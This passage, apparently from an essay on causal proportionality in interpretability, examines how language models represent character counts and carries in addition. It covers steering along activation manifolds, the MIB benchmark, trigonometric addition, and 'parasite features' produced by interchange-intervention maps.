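| Fixed strength, untuned | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Fixed strength, tuned | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best possible strength | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

Landing in the basin helps, especially on text unlike that used for tuning. But tuning a single strength achieves most of the improvement without any knowledge of basins. The adaptive method also falls short of the best possible strength, which shows that two activations in the same basin can have different effects. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for one word in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a surface of their own.

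### A count that runs along a curve

Some tasks require a network to track a quantity. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to work out how many characters the current line contains, subtract that from the width, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word.

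They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 characters. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Despite the curvature, a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of activations, predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985. Ten features, found by a method that breaks activations down into simpler parts, are active on overlapping stretches of the curve. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

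If the counts lay on a straight line instead of a curve, the model would have to spread 150 of them over an enormous range or crowd them so closely that it confused neighbouring ones. The curve also lets one part of the model rotate the count until it lines up with the line width, and so detect when the two are nearly equal. With a single dimension, it could only multiply the two numbers, and the result would keep rising without marking the end of the line.

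To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a 42-character line and replaced its average activations with those for other character counts. Replacing them only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line. Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise.

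The count is a graded variable with one dimension, although the model needs six dimensions to store it. Fixing all six activations would give more detail than the count requires, since they also record how far a particular activation strays from the curve. Probes that chose among the 150 possible values had a typical error of 5 characters. If all 150 were equally likely and the errors followed a bell curve, the probes would recover about 3 of the 7.2 bits in an exact count, enough to distinguish about eight values. So 150 separate values would be too fine a description of what these probes can read from the model, and two would be much too coarse.

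Something like a binary variable appears near the end of the calculation. The model represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly separate dimensions, so a flat boundary can divide the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. "The next word would not fit" is the proportional answer if we ask only why the model broke this line, but we need the count to explain how its behaviour changes with the width of the page. T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* found similar features in other models, each with a response that rises to a peak and then falls.

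### Moving along the curve

If a network's activations for different values of a quantity lie on a curve, a straight-line intervention may change more than that quantity. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives an example in which a language model's predictions about a number follow a bell curve. The researchers computed the model's average activations for each of two bell curves, one with a mean of 300 and the other with a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. They then steered in a straight line from the first average towards the second. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions had become much more spread out. When the researchers instead followed the path through the activations for intermediate means, the mean moved and the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

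The mean is therefore a graded variable, but adding a fixed vector is a poor way to set it. Moving along that straight line changes the spread as well as the mean, so in Woodward's terms it is not an intervention on the mean alone. An experimenter who used this method might wrongly conclude that the model could not represent an intermediate mean with an ordinary spread. Describing the full output requires at least two dimensions, one for the mean and one for the spread.

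*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* shows that, in the tasks it covers, the distance between two points along the surface of natural activations matches the distance between the outputs they produce. This makes a tolerance easier to choose. With the sigmoid, a given error in p could correspond to a large or tiny change in h, depending on the colour. Where the two distances match, a tolerance on the output corresponds to steps of the same length everywhere on the surface, so a researcher can group the activations evenly, though she still has to decide how long the steps should be.

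## A trained network's case: the carry in two-digit addition

A language model completes "36 + 59 =" with 95, and we want to know why the tens digit is 9. We might explain it using the method children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, so we write 5 and carry 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9. In this explanation, the carry is the cause. But we could also cite a more detailed cause, such as that the units digits add up to 15, or that they are 6 and 9.

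To compare these candidates, we keep the tens digits at 3 and 5 and vary the units digits, which gives 100 pairs. If all are equally likely, the tens digit of the answer is 9 for the 45 pairs that produce a carry and 8 for the other 55. The candidates are values of three variables:

- CARRY: whether the units digits add up to 10 or more (2 values, 0.99 bits)
- SUM: what they add up to (19 values, 4.03 bits)
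- PAIR: which two digits they are (100 values, 6.64 bits)

The table shows what the four versions of proportionality imply about why the tens digit is 9 rather than 8 in any model that adds correctly. The last row adds Gebharter and Eronen's ratio.

| Version | CARRY | SUM | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yablo | required and enough | not required | not required |
| Woodward's (P*) | nothing omitted | nothing omitted | nothing omitted |
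| List and Menzies | a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Mutual information | 0.99 bits | 0.99 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Proportionality ratio | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If we replace 59 with 58, the units digits add to 14 and the tens digit is still 9. On Yablo's account, and on List and Menzies's, this change rules out both SUM and PAIR. Woodward's (P*) and mutual information leave all three tied, as they did RED and EXACT in the colour network.

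The verdicts change if we ask why the whole answer is 95. With the tens digits fixed, there are 19 possible answers, from 80 to 98, one for each value of SUM.

| Version | CARRY | SUM | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yablo | not enough | required and enough | not required |
| Woodward's (P*) | omits most of the pattern | nothing omitted | nothing omitted |
| List and Menzies | depends on the innermost sphere | a cause | depends on closeness |
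| Mutual information | 0.99 bits | 4.03 bits | 4.03 bits |
| Proportionality ratio | 0.25 | 1 | 0.61 |

List and Menzies' test has trouble with PAIR because the result depends on which alternatives to 6 and 9 are closest. If the closest ones change only one digit, none of them adds up to 15, so the answer is never 95 and the exact digits count as a cause. But if 7 and 8 are just as close, the answer can still be 95 and the exact digits don't count. CARRY passes only if the innermost sphere leaves out every pair that carries but gives an answer other than 95.

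The figures in bits depend on the tens digits being fixed. If those also varied, with every digit equally likely, the tens digit of the answer would be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, whether or not there was a carry. CARRY by itself would then provide 0 bits of information about that digit. Yet a carry would still raise the digit by one in every sum (or turn a 9 into a 0).

### Looking for the carry inside two models

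So far we have changed only the prompt, and every network that adds correctly responds to such changes in the same way. The verdicts are therefore about addition, not about how a particular network does it. To learn whether a network computes a carry, we have to look for one in its activations.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting language models, tested how well existing methods do this in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. In one example, the model receives 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and the researchers replace the suspected carry with its value from a run on 30 + 47, which does not. If they have found the carry, the answer should drop from 42 to 32. The table shows each method's interchange-intervention accuracy (the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer) at its best layer, counting only sums the model gets right.

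| What the method replaces | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 36 | 46 |
| Selected units | 45 | 64 |
| Selected principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) | 45 | 61 |
| Selected features from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into simpler parts) | 46 | 60 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search, which trains them to make the swaps succeed | 37 | 66 |

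Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance and the Llama results as showing faint signs of success. By comparison, distributed alignment search scored 93 on Llama when it was used to look for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

Even 66 may overstate how well the method finds the carry. Half of the swaps used random pairs of sums, and about half of those need no change in the answer, so a method that did nothing would score about 25. The other half used pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, which have the same tens digits and whose answers, 92 and 82, differ only by the carry. The predicted answer after this swap is 82, the same as the answer to the second sum. If all the pairs in this half are like that, a method that copied the second answer would score about 50 overall without finding a carry.

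Llama writes 95 as a single token, while Gemma writes the 9 and the 5 separately. So the question "why 9?" is about a whole Gemma token but only part of a Llama token. Mueller and colleagues think this difference in tokenization probably explains why Llama scored higher. They also suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that linear methods miss.

The benchmark later became a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the only team to enter the part on locating variables made significant gains, partly by using non-linear maps. Gains from non-linear maps are hard to interpret, because a flexible enough map can fit an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

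### Adding without carrying

Networks can also add in other ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this combination a helix.

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles, as with hours on a clock. On the circle of 100, each unit is a turn of 3.6°. So 36 is at 129.6°, 59 is at 212.4°, and their sum is 342°, which is the position of 95. On the circle of 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 36 and 59 are at 216° and 324°. These add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. This method doesn't involve checking whether 6 + 9 is at least 10.

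Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation for that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. A general-purpose approximation with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. Removing the helix from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the activations entirely.

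In GPT-J, a few attention heads (components that move information between words) bring both helices to the last position, mainly in layers 9 to 14. Later layers combine them into a helix for the answer and then use it to produce the output. The evidence for these steps comes mostly from GPT-J. The helix did worse than the general-purpose approximation on three of five other number tasks, so it probably doesn't fully describe how these models represent numbers.

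*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku divides the work differently, between parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, and another works out its units digit. Together they could replace a carry. If the estimate puts the answer in the range 88 to 97 and the other path finds that it ends in 5, only 95 fits both. So the estimate can be several numbers out and the answer will still be right.

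Lindsey and colleagues traced these paths in a simplified copy of the model, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They therefore check their findings by intervening on the original model. In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the state is an intermediate step. The benchmark's tests for a carry did not produce equally clear evidence.

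*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also supports treating the digits separately. In three-digit sums, intervening on the neurons for one digit position changed only that digit of the answer. The researchers used sums without carries to isolate the digits, so the result doesn't show how one digit would affect the next.

### Several variables that fit the same task

A task can make steps other than the carry look natural. Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. It could start by adding X and Y, Y and Z, or X and Z. Each of these partial sums is proportional in the same way as the carry. For example, once we fix X + Y, the separate values of X and Y make no difference to the answer. All three sums are therefore good candidates for an intermediate variable, and we can't choose among them from the task alone.

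Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, without errors. They then searched each layer for the partial sums X + Y, X + Z and Y + Z. Up to layer 4 the model held the numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had added them all. No partial sum completely fitted the layers in between, but X + Y fitted best, perhaps because the model processes the numbers from left to right, so Z can't affect how it processes Y.

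They concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, so they combined the candidate algorithms into one causal model. Depending on the input, this model uses a different intermediate variable or none. A model with no intermediate variables is never wrong but explains nothing about the inside of the network, while one that assigns a variable to every input makes more mistakes. At each level of accuracy, the combined model covered more inputs than any single algorithm.

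This resembles Woodward's mixed explanations, since it adds a fact about the input wherever one coarse variable is not enough. It also fits List and Menzies, who judge a cause separately for each run. "X + Y was 9" may be a difference-maker inside the network on one input and not on another, even though X + Y is equally relevant to the arithmetic in both.

### Where a carry is easier to find

*PLOT* (2026) looks for carry variables in a small recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and keeps only 16 numbers from each step to the next. The network adds two four-digit binary numbers, starting from the right. When it reaches a new pair of digits, it no longer has access to the earlier ones, and the only information it needs from them to compute the new digit of the answer is the carry. The 16 numbers must therefore contain the carry in some form. Language models have access to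 all the digits at once, so their design doesn't require them to store the carry.

A language model may also write the carry down. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that set out four-digit additions column by column and state the carry into each column in words, so the researchers could change the carry without changing the rest of the arithmetic. Here the carry is a variable in the text, however the model adds when it answers without written working.

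*The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives some evidence of an unwritten carry. It examines longer sums in Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models and traces many wrong digits to an error in an internal carry. When a digit is off by one, the researchers infer that the model's carry was off by one in the same direction. These errors also form a pattern in the activations, while other errors are more scattered.

However, inferring a carry error from a tens digit that is one too low assumes that the model uses a carry. A model could make the same mistake without one if one path estimated the sum while a parallel path found its last digit. If the estimate wrongly placed 36 + 59 between 83 and 92, and the other path correctly found a final 5, the model would answer 85 instead of 95.

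### A carry that the map supplied

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) revisited the benchmark's task with Llama-3.1 8B. Distributed alignment search normally only rotates the activations before swapping part of them, and this hadn't been enough to find a carry. They added a small step, a linear transformation of two of the rotated dimensions. The swaps then worked well, and the model appeared to have a carry variable after all.

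They then examined those two dimensions at layer 20, where the swaps worked best. Sums with a carry differed from sums without one along one direction, but moving an activation along it did not change the answer. Moving an activation along the perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten, but sums with and without a carry did not differ along that direction. When the map swapped the "carry", it used the difference between the sums along the first direction to move the activation along the second.

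Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and they support this reading in three ways:

- They erased the two dimensions. Accuracy on two-digit addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before. Erasing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average.
- They trained a map that used the same difference between the sums to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no real carry would do.
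- They made a language model's choice between "is" and "are" appear to depend on whether the subject was a man or a woman, although English has no such rule.

The small loss from erasing this feature is the strongest evidence that the model doesn't rely on it for carries. If it did, it could not add correctly without the feature. Always treating the carry as 0 would make 45% of the sums wrong, and always treating it as 1 would make 55% wrong. The small loss isn't conclusive, because a network can sometimes compensate for a missing component, as Sutter and colleagues point out. They also leave open the possibility that Llama has a real carry in some non-linear form.

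They prove that, under certain conditions, researchers can always find such features with a linear map. Roughly, one direction must separate the inputs clearly, another must control the output, and the inputs within each group must not be too spread out. Under stricter conditions a rotation is enough, so restricting researchers to simple maps doesn't remove the problem.

### Detecting the mismatch

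A variable can therefore be proportional to a task even if the network doesn't compute it. "The model wrote 9 because the units digits produced a carry" may still be true as a claim about the prompt, since the model would have written 8 without the carry. But it doesn't follow that some state inside the model represents the carry and passes it on to the tens digit.

Suppose a researcher has found a feature that she thinks is the carry. The table shows how four experiments would turn out if she is right, and if she has found a parasite feature instead.

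| Experiment | Real carry | Parasite feature |
|---|---|---|
| Change the units digits in the prompt so that they no longer carry | 9 becomes 8 | 9 becomes 8 |
| Swap in the feature from a sum that doesn't carry | 9 becomes 8 | 9 becomes 8 |
| Erase the feature | many sums go wrong | almost no change |
| Change only the direction that separates sums with and without a carry | 9 becomes 8 | no change |

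Erasing the feature tests whether the model would still have written 9 without it. Yablo, like List and Menzies in their negative conditional, requires that the model would not have written 9 without a cause of the 9. The parasite feature fails this requirement, so it is not a cause on either account. However, if the network has a backup for a real carry, the same experiment could make the real carry appear to have no effect.

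Woodward's minimal test does not detect the parasite feature if we treat it as a single variable, because swapping it changes the answer. (P*) doesn't detect it either, since the swaps show exactly the dependence we would expect of a carry. But we can change each of its two directions without changing the other, so by Woodward's rule they should be separate variables. Once we separate them, the last experiment in the table shows that the direction that registers the carry has no effect on the answer.

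The information measures have the same weakness. If every swap succeeds, the parasite feature carries as many bits about the tens digit as a real carry would, and its proportionality ratio is just as high. We can detect the problem with these measures only by applying them to the two directions separately. The direction that registers the carry then has 0 bits.

These experiments require a candidate feature. To tell whether it represents the carry or an estimate of the answer's size, the researcher should also choose pairs of sums that have the same answer but differ in whether they carry. For example, 36 + 59 and 42 + 53 both make 95, but only the first carries. Replacing the feature's value in 36 + 59 with its value from 42 + 53 should change the model's answer to 85 if the feature represents the carry, but leave it at 95 if the feature represents an estimate. Random pairs seldom provide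 this test, since two random sums of numbers from 0 to 99 share an answer only about once in 150 pairs. A parasite feature could still pass the test, so she would also need to erase the feature.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare networks using a method that doesn't require locating a variable. They built networks that used six known algorithms to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. They made 100 variants of each network, then measured how hard it was to distinguish two algorithms by their networks' activations, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against each other but only 0.01 against the counting ones, although all the networks did the task almost perfectly.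 A researcher could do the same for addition by building some networks that carry and others that combine an estimate with a units digit, then seeing which of them a trained language model resembles.
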